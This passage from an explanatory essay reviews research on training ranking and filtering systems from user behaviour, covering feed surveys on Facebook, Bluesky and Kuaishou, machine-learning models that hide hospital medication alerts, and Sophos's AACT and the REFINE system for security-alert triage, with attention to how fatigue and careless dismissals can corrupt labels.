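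The ranking can then use the predicted answer alongside predicted clicks. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one way to do this. Facebook asks randomly selected viewers how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict their answers from the main system's existing predictions, and videos move up or down the ranking according to their scores. When Facebook's older rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Better ratings are to be expected because the model was trained on the same survey, but the rise in engagement suggests that the platform didn't have to give up activity to get them.

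What a system learns from a survey depends on the question. In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answer to a model that predicts next-day return raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video was worth the user's time or matched their interests made no significant difference. In a 14-day test, ranking by predicted intention to return increased sessions per user by only 0.03%, while "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%. The question suits a company that wants people to come back, but a person may expect to come back and still regret it. The survey therefore brings the reward closer to retention than to satisfaction on reflection.

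Users can also object without being asked. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) created simulated users that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to clear it from their recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average, but 44% of the real users they surveyed didn't know the button existed. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use such controls, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from several platforms. The rare clicks can still be useful. When Facebook used them to predict dislikes and ranked posts accordingly, ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

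### Field tests of other feeds

Most outside researchers can't change a platform's algorithm, but researchers in two recent experiments found ways around this. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a test on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, one ranked by predicted engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. This is good evidence that ranking by engagement itself amplifies outrage, because the researchers controlled the algorithms and assigned users at random. A third feed gave less weight to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. After the election, its users reported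 enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter desktop users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. For up to six months, 9,386 participants got either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives. The changes included promoting constructive posts and adding news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so X's own ranking apparently didn't maximize the time people spent there.

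Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from two of the alternatives, the one that added news and the one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. A version that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility between the parties without a significant loss in reported experience. The researchers chose these rankings for their social effects, and neither experiment ranked posts by each user's own stated preferences.

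### Few answers, selective answers and hasty answers

Surveys produce very little data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. If a developer mixes the answers in with the clicks, the clicks outnumber them so heavily that the answers have little effect. Kuaishou therefore trains a separate part of the model on the answers, then trains the main ranking to match that part's predictions of which of two videos is more satisfying.

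Predicting the missing answers is hard. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Facebook and YouTube may do better, but a ranking "by satisfaction" is mostly a ranking by predicted satisfaction, and the predictions often rely on the same clicks that the survey was meant to correct.

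Users who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. *USM* (2024) trains a model to estimate how likely each user is to submit a survey, so that developers can give more weight to answers from people who rarely respond, much as search engines do for clicks on results that people rarely see. This correction will miss people who skip the survey because they are annoyed, if nothing else in the log shows their annoyance.

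People who answer may not think for long. Kuaishou's questionnaire appears during the video, after at least seven seconds or half its length, and takes one tap. This makes it easy to answer and ties the answer to the video, but the tap may be as impulsive as a like. Kuaishou checked the answers by showing that satisfied viewers also engaged more than usual with the video. That helps rule out random tapping, but it can't show that the answers correct the clicks in cases where the two should differ. The question's wording also introduces errors. Workshop participants had found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry.

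Even users who answer carefully can judge only by what they know. YouTube points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Because viewers' satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, YouTube also uses human evaluators to judge the quality of news and information.

### Do clicks reveal what people really want?

A defender of clicks can reply that people show what they want by what they do, but tend to give respectable answers in surveys. Someone might enjoy celebrity gossip every evening and still say in a survey that they would like more science. On this view, Kleinberg and colleagues' decision to count only considered preferences is a value judgement that favours what users say in surveys over what they choose to watch.

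Long experiments give this reply some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite tests in which Facebook and Instagram switched some users to a mostly chronological feed. Over three months, the time those users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept a group on a chronological feed for years, and its members saw about 38% fewer posts per day. If the engagement-ranked feed were only a trap, people might have tired of it. But these companies' normal feeds also used measures of quality, so the tests don't show that clicks alone kept people there. And in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a return visit shows only that satisfaction is above zero. For example, the user in the last row of the table keeps returning with a satisfaction of 0.2, although 3.0 was possible.

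The Twitter audit doesn't fit very well with the reasonable worry that users give respectable answers. Participants' choices removed attacks on their own side but left attacks on the other side about as common as before. People who wanted to look good would presumably have rejected hostile tweets whoever the target was, so these choices look more like candour.

Users' short-term behaviour can also differ from their long-term behaviour. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. When Facebook removed some of its quality measures, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Both results are based on behaviour, so even a developer who distrusts surveys has reason not to train on quick reactions alone.

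### Tiredness or ordinary impulse

None of these studies separates tiredness from ordinary impulse. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the chance of acting on impulse stays the same throughout a session, whether the user is fresh or tired. The field experiments randomised the feed but didn't vary or measure how tired people were. Milli and colleagues mention fatigue only as something that might have affected their survey, since participants had to rate about twenty tweets. YouTube's post comes closest, but only with an anecdote in which its author admits to having stayed up late watching random videos.

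An experiment could show people posts at random times of day and ask them the next morning, when they are rested, which ones they had been glad to see. If clicks matched the morning answers well at noon but badly at midnight, tiredness would be a likely cause of the mismatch. If the mismatch was about the same at both times, ordinary impulse would be enough to explain it.

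## Hospital medication alerts: learning from overrides

Fatigue is more central to research on hospital alerts than to research on search or social feeds. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's record and may show an alert, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug, takes another drug that interacts with it, or has kidneys too weak for the usual dose. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, which means dismissing it and going ahead. Some systems also ask for a reason, which the doctor picks from a menu or types in.

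Doctors override most of these alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a 2006 review that put the override rate at 49–96%. A later review of 23 studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found almost the same range, 46–96%. A hospital that wants fewer interruptions could train a model to predict which alerts doctors will override, and then hide those. This is sensible if doctors override only useless alerts, but if they also override important ones without reading them, it is dangerous because the model could learn to hide those too.

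### Overload or desensitisation

Most people in the field blame alert fatigue for the high override rates, but Ancker and colleagues point out that people use the term to mean different things. Some mean overload, where clinicians get more information than they have time to sort and uninformative alerts make the sorting harder. If that is the problem, a hospital should cut uninformative alerts. Others mean desensitisation, where clinicians respond to a new alert at first and then get used to it. In that case, the hospital should retire old alerts or change how they look.

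To compare the accounts, the researchers used records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, but clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

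Clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with a 30% relative drop for each additional reminder (from 20% to 14%, for example). Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. It did not change measurably with the number of patients and visits a clinician handled, which are the measures closest to ordinary tiredness from a heavy workload.

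The test of desensitisation used six reminders that the network introduced during the study. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak followed by a decline, probably because patients who came in later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

The data therefore favoured overload but don't settle the matter. Six reminders is a small sample, and none was a drug alert. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their evidence for overload compares different clinicians, who have different patients, and one result pointed the other way, since clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. There were also over a million alerts, so the researchers couldn't check which overrides were mistakes. Dismissing a repeated alert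 is often correct, because a patient who refused a vaccine in March may well refuse it in June.

The study also found that when clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted the first one. Repeats made up nearly a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts. A training set that counts each repeat separately gives one decision the weight of several, so if the first override was a mistake, the mistake is counted several times. The label also depends on who gets the alert. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, even after the researchers adjusted for patient complexity, though both rates were below 1%.

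### Models that decide which alerts to hide

Poly, Islam and colleagues, who also wrote the 2020 review, built a model to predict whether a physician would accept or reject an alert. Their paper, *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (2020), used 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered an alert at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. The model's features included the patient's sex, the diagnosis, the drug, the hospital department and the physician's identity.

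Given one accepted and one rejected alert, the best version, a neural network, rated the accepted one higher 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.94). When it had to give a yes-or-no answer, it wrongly predicted rejection for about one in eight of the accepted alerts. The team proposed hiding alerts the model predicts a physician will reject, or showing them less intrusively, and emailing each physician a weekly list. They had not yet put the model into use, and they did not check whether the rejected alerts were clinically unimportant.

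Including the physician's identity lets the model learn that a particular doctor rejects nearly every alert. That helps it predict the doctor's next response, but the doctor's patients may need the warnings as much as other patients do. Poly and colleagues conclude that acceptance depended heavily on the individual physician, however accurate the system's medical knowledge was. They present this as a reason to personalise alerts, but it is also a reason to doubt that a doctor's response shows whether an alert was needed.

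In *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020) went further and hid alerts from working clinicians. NYU Langone, their hospital system in New York, showed a reminder in a side tab when a patient was due for a shingles vaccine. Clinicians responded at 16% of visits and ordered the vaccine at 5%. The model learned to predict whether a clinician would respond to the reminder in any way or order the vaccine. This label has an advantage over "accepted or rejected" because it counts a recorded patient refusal as a response, and a clinician who records one has evidently dealt with the reminder.

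The features covered the clinician's role, specialty and recent number of visits, the patient's demographics and vaccine history, and, most importantly, the clinician's past responses to the same reminder. Clinicians' response rates ranged from 0% to 92%. Every day the system retrained on the previous day's data, scored the next day's appointments and hid the reminder for roughly the lowest-scoring half. In a test on past data, clinicians had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 reminders that the model ranked lowest.

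The pilot ran for six weeks, with the model on in alternate weeks.

| Weekly average | Model off | Model on |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders shown | 6,124 | 3,541 |
| Reminders that got a response | 1,162 | 1,118 |
| Vaccine orders | 331 | 326 |

Reminders fell by 42%, while the small drops in responses and orders could be due to chance. Vaccine orders are better evidence than a prediction score because they are close to the reminder's purpose. But with only three weeks in each condition, the pilot could easily have missed a 10% fall in orders. Chen and colleagues also report that the signal-to-noise ratio nearly doubled on one definition. They counted ignored reminders as noise, so hiding reminders that clinicians would ignore was bound to raise the ratio.

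The researchers call the hidden reminders "clinically insignificant", but they did not review the patients' charts, and they note that nobody can measure how clinicians would have responded to reminders they never saw. A patient whose doctor ignores vaccine reminders may still need the vaccine. Daily retraining could keep reminders hidden permanently if the system counts each hidden one as another that got no response. A clinician who ignored reminders during a bad month might then never see them again, unless the hospital keeps showing a random sample of those the model would hide.

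A larger study set a stricter limit on how many heeded alerts its model could hide. The model could have cut medication alerts at one academic medical center by 54%, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) adds that the study used about 3.5 million alerts and required the model to keep at least 99% of those that clinicians had heeded. This requirement protects only the alerts that clinicians already heed. If they routinely ignore warnings about a dangerous combination of drugs, the model can hide every one of those warnings and still meet the requirement.

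### How often an override is a mistake

In several studies, pharmacists or physicians read patients' charts and judged, by criteria agreed in advance, whether each override was appropriate. The table gives results from two of the studies in the review by Poly and colleagues, one of outpatients and one of intensive care patients. A dash means the review gives no figure for that type of alert.

| Type of alert | Override rate, outpatients | Appropriate overrides, outpatients | Override rate, intensive care | Appropriate overrides, intensive care |
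|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 84% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 92% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 97% | 88% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 2% | 14% |
| Dose | – | – | 97% | 44% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | – | – |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85% | 57% | – | – |

In the outpatient study, clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, and about half of the overrides were appropriate, according to HealthExec's news report *Study*. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones. A developer who labeled every overridden alert as useless would mislabel about 60 of every 1,000 allergy alerts and about 690 of every 1,000 kidney alerts. A model given only the override rates would be about equally likely to hide either type.

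A developer can't fix this by trusting overrides for some types of alert and distrusting them for others, because the pattern varies between hospitals. In intensive care, reviewers agreed with 88% of the overrides of kidney alerts. About half of those overridden alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered the electrolyte alerts clinically insignificant. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that allergy overrides were among those reviewers most often judged inappropriate, although they look safe in both columns of the table.

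Treating overridden alerts as useless is sometimes nearly right. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) examined 20 alerts that physicians frequently overrode and found that only 7.3% of the alerts were clinically appropriate. Hiding most of them would have done little harm. The study also found that many physicians who seemed to accept an alert entered the same prescription again later, so it counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A model trained on the raw log would have counted those alerts as successful.

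All five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked at harm from drugs found more of it after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones. In the intensive care study, possible or definite harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. These are associations, and for most of the events the reviewers couldn't be sure that the drug was the cause. Harm can also be rare. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier study of more than 47,000 overrides in intensive care, where researchers found seven harmful drug events in the sample they examined.

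Chart reviews seldom show whether fatigue caused a mistake, because someone who overrides a valid kidney alert may have read it and disagreed.

### Asking experts and reading the reasons

Physicians may be right to override an alert because it has a fault that somebody could fix. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that tells physicians to verify a new patient's home medications. It fires if the physician opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. Physicians are right to dismiss the alert then, but a model that learned to hide it would leave the timing fault in place and might also hide the alert when someone did need to check the list.

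Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee used predicted dismissals to find such faults. The centre's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a model trained on two years of staff responses to predict for which patients they would dismiss an alert. From the model's patterns, the researchers suggested changes to the rules that trigger alerts, and experts could accept or refuse each suggestion. Some patterns pointed to what the researchers call "downstream issues beyond the alerts themselves" (Medical Xpress, 2024). Using override data this way is much safer than hiding alerts automatically, because a person considers why staff dismiss an alert before anyone changes it, but it takes more work. In an earlier Vanderbilt programme, clinicians and experts took alerts through a ten-step review and cut unnecessary alerts by 15%.

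Clinicians' written reasons could make the work quicker. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), by another Vanderbilt team, gives examples of comments on a flu vaccine alert: "patient declined", "out of season" and "defer to primary team". In the first case the alert may have been correct, in the second it came at the wrong time of year, and in the third it went to the wrong person. All three look the same in a log that stores only the override. Comments can also reveal software errors. Emergency staff often overrode an alert recommending insulin because the patient was already on it, and investigators found that the alert's logic missed some earlier doses.

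Staff at Vanderbilt wrote 85,886 such comments in a year, too many for anyone to read regularly. Liu and colleagues took 3,919 comments on eight alerts and had two physicians and GPT-4 summarise the reasons separately. Five experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. GPT-4's summaries scored 3.4 for completeness, against 2.7 for the physicians', and the scores for clarity, accuracy and usefulness were about the same. One physician left out that patients who were up and walking didn't need treatment to prevent blood clots, and the other misread "ambulatory" in the comments as "outpatient". The team estimated that summarising a year of comments on 195 alerts would cost $8.17.

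The study didn't test whether the summaries led to better alerts or safer patients. Newer language models would probably write better summaries, but they can't supply reasons that clinicians never gave. At the two Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason. Before the Vanderbilt analysis, the team discarded comments that were empty, consisted of a single character or said only "ok" or "n/a". Staff probably entered many of these just to get past the box, the same habit that makes the overrides unreliable. Reasons chosen from a menu can be unreliable too. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons in the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, and a clinician can select it without planning to monitor the patient.

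### Learning from what happens to patients

Labeling alerts by whether an override harmed the patient would avoid relying on the clinician's click, but a model can't learn much from seven harmful events. Such a label would also count an alert as unnecessary when the doctor heeded it, changed the drug, and the patient stayed well, even though the alert may have prevented harm.

Some alerts are easier to check against what happened to the patient. If a patient has a recorded allergy to a drug but has since taken it without trouble, the allergy alert is probably false. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses such records to find false alerts, and warns that models trained on clinicians' responses may perpetuate poor decisions. The method works only if the patient has already taken the drug, so it can't be used to check a warning about a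 first dose.

### What trials have tested

Tiering sorts alerts by severity, so that only the serious ones interrupt the doctor. The best test of tiering is a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, published in *The Lancet* in 2024. Experts chose which drug interactions posed a high risk in intensive care, and the units turned off alerts about the others. Patients then received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations, according to *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a report from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. The trial is persuasive because it measured the drugs patients received instead of doctors' clicks on alerts, and because experts used clinical judgement, rather than the override rate, to choose which alerts to remove. It didn't establish that fewer patients came to harm.

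*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) reviewed research published up to March 2024 on three remedies: tiering alerts, requiring a written justification for overriding serious ones, and using machine learning to hide alerts. Each had proved workable at single sites, but nobody had tested any of them in a randomised trial at several sites with harm from drugs as the main outcome, and this remains the main gap. The evidence for machine learning was even more limited. Of the ten hospital studies that Graafsma and colleagues found, only two had put their system into practice, and none had tested it on another hospital's data.

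Other systems look for unusual prescriptions, such as a dose far outside the normal range, instead of relying on override labels. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that one of these, MedAware, produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the older rules at an Israeli hospital and over eight times as many changes to prescriptions. The second figure is true only per alert. In Graafsma and colleagues' review, the older rules produced 37.1 alerts per 100 prescriptions, and 5.3% of those alerts led to a change, or about two changes per 100 prescriptions. MedAware produced 0.4 alerts per 100 prescriptions, and 43% of them led to a change, or about 0.17 changes. Some of the changes under the older rules may have been unnecessary, but a hospital that replaced those rules because of the per-alert figure could lose most of its corrections. MedAware's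 developers designed it to work alongside such rules.

A 2025 study of MedGuard, a similar system, has the same problem with using acceptance to measure success. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that MedGuard raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions and that physicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts, a far higher rate than most rule-based systems achieve. The study had no comparison group, and some of its authors worked for the vendor. Physicians could also accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which makes the prescription look justified without changing what the patient takes.

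## Security alerts: learning from analysts who close most of the queue

Most hospital systems that learn from dismissed alerts never got past the prototype stage. In computer security, one such system closed about 1.9 million alerts in six months without an analyst seeing them.

### The work of a security operations centre

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, often around the clock. Such teams typically have two to ten members, according to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026). Software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as a sign-in from an unusual place or one computer probing many others. An analyst looks up related records, then triages the alert, either closing it as harmless or escalating it for a fuller investigation.

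Closing an alert is usually right. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of network alerts from a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, where a nine-person team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. About one alert in 10,000 was related to a successful attack, so if only successful attacks count, an analyst who closed every alert unread would have been right about 99.99% of the time. At least 27% of alerts came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the software correctly detected something suspicious but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as a company's own security scanner probing its computers on a schedule.

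Practitioners interviewed by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) for *99% False Positives* attributed most false alarms to benign triggers, which analysts may choose to ignore. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) describes ignoring a type of alert as rational when harmless local behaviour explains it. It also cites a security vendor's 2023 survey, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. So an analyst may close an alert because they recognise a harmless cause, such as a scanner, or because they have no time to look.

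### How AACT learns from analysts

The security company Sophos monitors the networks of many clients. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that predicts whether Sophos's analysts would place an alert in an investigation. An investigation is a file that collects everything about one suspected incident and goes to the client with suggested remedies.

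If analysts don't place an alert in an investigation, it immediately gets the label "benign". If they do, it usually gets its label only after further review, which may find that it was harmless. Analysts' dismissals therefore get a second check only if a client reports a mistake.

AACT works in four steps:

1. It sorts alerts into about 4,000 categories, based on the rule that raised the alert or on its title.
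2. For each category, it calculates an investigation rate, which is the number of alerts that analysts placed in an investigation divided by the number they dealt with. It does this over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, for the client alone and for all clients together. It calculates similar rates for the user accounts and computers named in the alert.
3. A model made of many small decision trees combines these rates with other facts, such as how long ago the category last appeared, and estimates the chance that an analyst would investigate.
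4. If that chance is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert. Otherwise the alert goes to an analyst, with a score from 0 to 10 and the main reasons for it.

The client's own investigation rate for the category had the largest effect on the predictions. AACT therefore mostly predicts that analysts will treat an alert as they recently treated similar ones. It can respond quickly to a new attack because each decision updates the rates within five minutes, without retraining the model. But a careless closure can lower the scores of similar alerts just as quickly, although the 7-day and 30-day rates soften the effect. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' errors can cause wrong predictions in this way.

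AACT handles missing decisions better than some of the systems described earlier. An alert still waiting in the queue doesn't count as a dismissal, because the rates include only alerts that analysts have dealt with. However, a category with no decisions in the period gets a rate of zero, the same as one that analysts always closed. This resembles the search engine's mistake of treating unseen results as rejected. Other inputs, such as the time since the category last appeared, help the model tell the two cases apart, but Turcotte and colleagues say starting from a prior estimate would be more principled.

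### How tired analysts could mislead the system

This example uses invented numbers to show how fatigue could affect the rates. Suppose analysts correctly judge every alert they examine and close the rest unread. They are tired of category A, which produces many false alarms, so they examine few of its alerts.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that are real attacks | 10% | 3% |
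| Alerts that analysts examine | 20% | 90% |
| Alerts placed in an investigation | 2% | 2.7% |
| Real attacks labelled benign, per 1,000 alerts | 80 | 3 |

Category A is more than three times as dangerous as B, but B has the higher investigation rate. A system that used only this rate, with a threshold of 2.5%, would close every alert in A and send every alert in B to the analysts. It would close 100 real attacks for every 1,000 alerts in A. This is the acceptance model with closing as the default, so more data wouldn't help.

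Analysts' attention may well vary between categories. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a review of research on the subject, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) report that analysts cope with too many alerts by skimming according to severity rating, relying too much on their tools' ratings, and writing rules that suppress whole groups of alerts. Repetition may also reduce attention, as it seemed to for the clinicians who accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. None of this shows that attention at Sophos varied as much as it does in the table.

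AACT's score could make uneven attention worse. An analyst who sees a low score, with the explanation that colleagues rarely investigate such alerts, may look less carefully and close the alert, which lowers the investigation rate further. Turcotte and colleagues present the explanations as a way to build trust, but didn't test whether the scores change analysts' decisions.

### Sophos's safeguards and results

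Sophos removes AACT's closures from the data before training a new version. Otherwise each closure would count as evidence that such alerts are harmless, even though nobody had checked. In a six-month dataset of about 1.2 million alerts, this removed 728,834. Analysts had placed 34% of the remaining 474,034 in an investigation, so they still closed about two-thirds of the alerts that reached them.

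Removing these closures would leave the model with no recent examples of the alerts it closes, so Sophos sends analysts an audit sample of alerts that AACT was about to close. The results go into later training and give a running estimate of AACT's errors.

Sophos stratifies the sample, drawing equally from each category. A simple random sample would consist mostly of the most common alerts and could miss rare attacks altogether. If one alert in 10,000 is connected with a successful attack, as at the Illinois centre, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including one. But a stratified sample over-represents rare categories, so an estimate of the overall error rate has to weight each category by its true share of alerts, much as search engines weight clicks from positions that few people look at.

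In six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Judging from the audit sample, it wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that should have been investigated (its false negative rate), or less than one alert per client per week. In nearly every case, the same attack had also raised other alerts that AACT did not close. It missed two incidents completely, and Turcotte and colleagues traced both to alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

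These two incidents are direct evidence that a system trained on analysts' decisions can repeat their mistakes and let an attack through. They don't show that fatigue caused the mistakes, since the paper doesn't report how busy the analysts were or how long they spent on the alerts. There may also have been more than two such incidents, because the count includes only those that somebody later discovered.

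Turcotte and colleagues say that Sophos's experts found the error rate acceptable because analysts facing a longer queue would mislabel more alerts. This is plausible, and closing alerts automatically may have given analysts more time for the rest. However, the paper doesn't compare analysts' accuracy with and without AACT, so it is unclear whether clients were safer overall.

### Errors that the auditors share

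An audit by analysts tests whether AACT agrees with them. If they believe a certain kind of alert is always harmless, they will close those alerts in the audit sample too, and the audit will count AACT's decision to close them as correct.

Inattention makes the measured false negative rate too low if analysts overlook a larger share of attacks in the audit sample than in their ordinary queue. If they overlook the same share in both, the rate stays about right, because the errors they find and the total attacks they find shrink in proportion. But AACT closes alerts in the categories that analysts seldom investigate, and these may be the ones they examine least. If they examined 20% of the alerts in the audit sample and 90% of those that AACT passes on to them (the invented figures from the table), a measured rate of 1.36% would correspond to a true rate of about 5.8%. Analysts might instead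 take extra care if they knew they were doing an audit, which would make the estimate more accurate.

A better audit needs answers that don't depend on the usual analysts working in the usual way. Sophos could give part of the sample to specialists with plenty of time, or plant simulated attacks in the queue. Yang and colleagues used detailed reports written after successful attacks. These reports are more reliable than quick decisions about alerts, but only 11 covered the four years of alert data, far too few to train a model. Network alerts also couldn't have revealed four of the 11 attacks, and an audit of alerts can't find attacks that didn't raise any.

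Turcotte and colleagues propose reducing the effect of mistakes by giving more weight to experienced analysts and to categories that several analysts have judged the same way. The second idea would help with one analyst's mistake, but not with a habit the whole team shares.

### How reliable analysts' decisions are

Moosmann and colleagues tested 12 full-time analysts at a European centre on six cases drawn from its own alerts. The analysts used their usual tools to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why. They made the right decision in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain the cases correctly.

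The wrong decisions show that labels can contain errors even when analysts know that researchers are watching. The poor explanations suggest that correct labels can also come from faulty reasoning. An analyst who correctly closes an alert for the wrong reason may close a real attack that looks similar the next day. The study covered one centre and six cases, and it didn't test the effect of tiredness.

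Evidence that attention declines comes mainly from laboratories. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) reports that performance on many tasks falls substantially within sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. But many of these tasks are boring and undemanding, whereas office workers may be busy and stressed, and the review says researchers still need to find out whether the results apply to them.

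Ndichu and colleagues define the loss of decision quality as an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy at a later time. This definition would allow a direct test, but their evidence that the loss occurs comes from analyst interviews and practitioner reports, neither of which measures accuracy during a shift. They also warn that labels made by tired analysts may contain the biases that newer training methods are supposed to correct.

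Their survey found little testing in live operation. Of 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts, 65 used public benchmarks and 13 used small datasets, simulations or no numerical test. Only nine used real alert data from a security centre or took place in one, and four of those nine shared authors with the survey. Only one of the 87 tested its method in more than one environment. The survey cites AACT as a real deployment but doesn't count it among the 87, because the authors added it after their search closed.

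Researchers can't yet use public data to tell whether analysts examined an alert before closing it. They would need data that combines analysts' decisions with how long the analysts took, which records they looked up, and how their decisions changed over many months. According to Ndichu and colleagues, no public dataset does this.

### When inconsistent labels are not mistakes

Chen, Long and Wang (2026), who study alerts at a large company, argue in *REFINE* that in many cases where two analysts label the same alert differently, both may be right. One may be protecting a more important computer, or the company may have changed its policy. An internet address that signalled a serious threat last month may be harmless today because a firewall now blocks it. They call such differences "operational judgment-scale divergence" and don't treat them as noise, whereas this section has so far treated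 wrong labels as errors that better attention could prevent.

REFINE uses a language model guided by written instructions. The model triages 100 past alerts, compares its decisions with the analysts', and revises the instructions over many rounds. REFINE accepts a final version of the instructions only if the model escalates every alert in this set that the analysts escalated. Among the versions that pass, it chooses the most accurate, and if none passes, all alerts go to people. After deployment, people check a sample of the alerts it closes, and a single missed threat triggers a new round of learning. Each round uses only recent decisions, so that the instructions don't reflect old standards.

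The researchers tested REFINE on 150 later alerts in each of four attack scenarios. In three, it escalated every alert that analysts had escalated, although one of these scenarios had only five such alerts. In the fourth, involving suspicious programs on a computer, it missed about 19% of them. Two other learning methods missed 42% and 51%, but the same language model with no learned instructions missed only 23%. The strict rule also made REFINE cautious. In the phishing scenario, for example, it closed only about a third of the alerts that analysts had closed.

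All these figures measure agreement with analysts' decisions. If an analyst had closed a real attack and REFINE escalated it, the test would count a false alarm, and the learning process would treat it as an error to correct. The rule against missing threats therefore covers only threats that analysts noticed. Using only recent decisions could also reinforce bad habits. If a team stops examining a category of alerts during a busy month, the next version may learn that closing them is the company's current standard.

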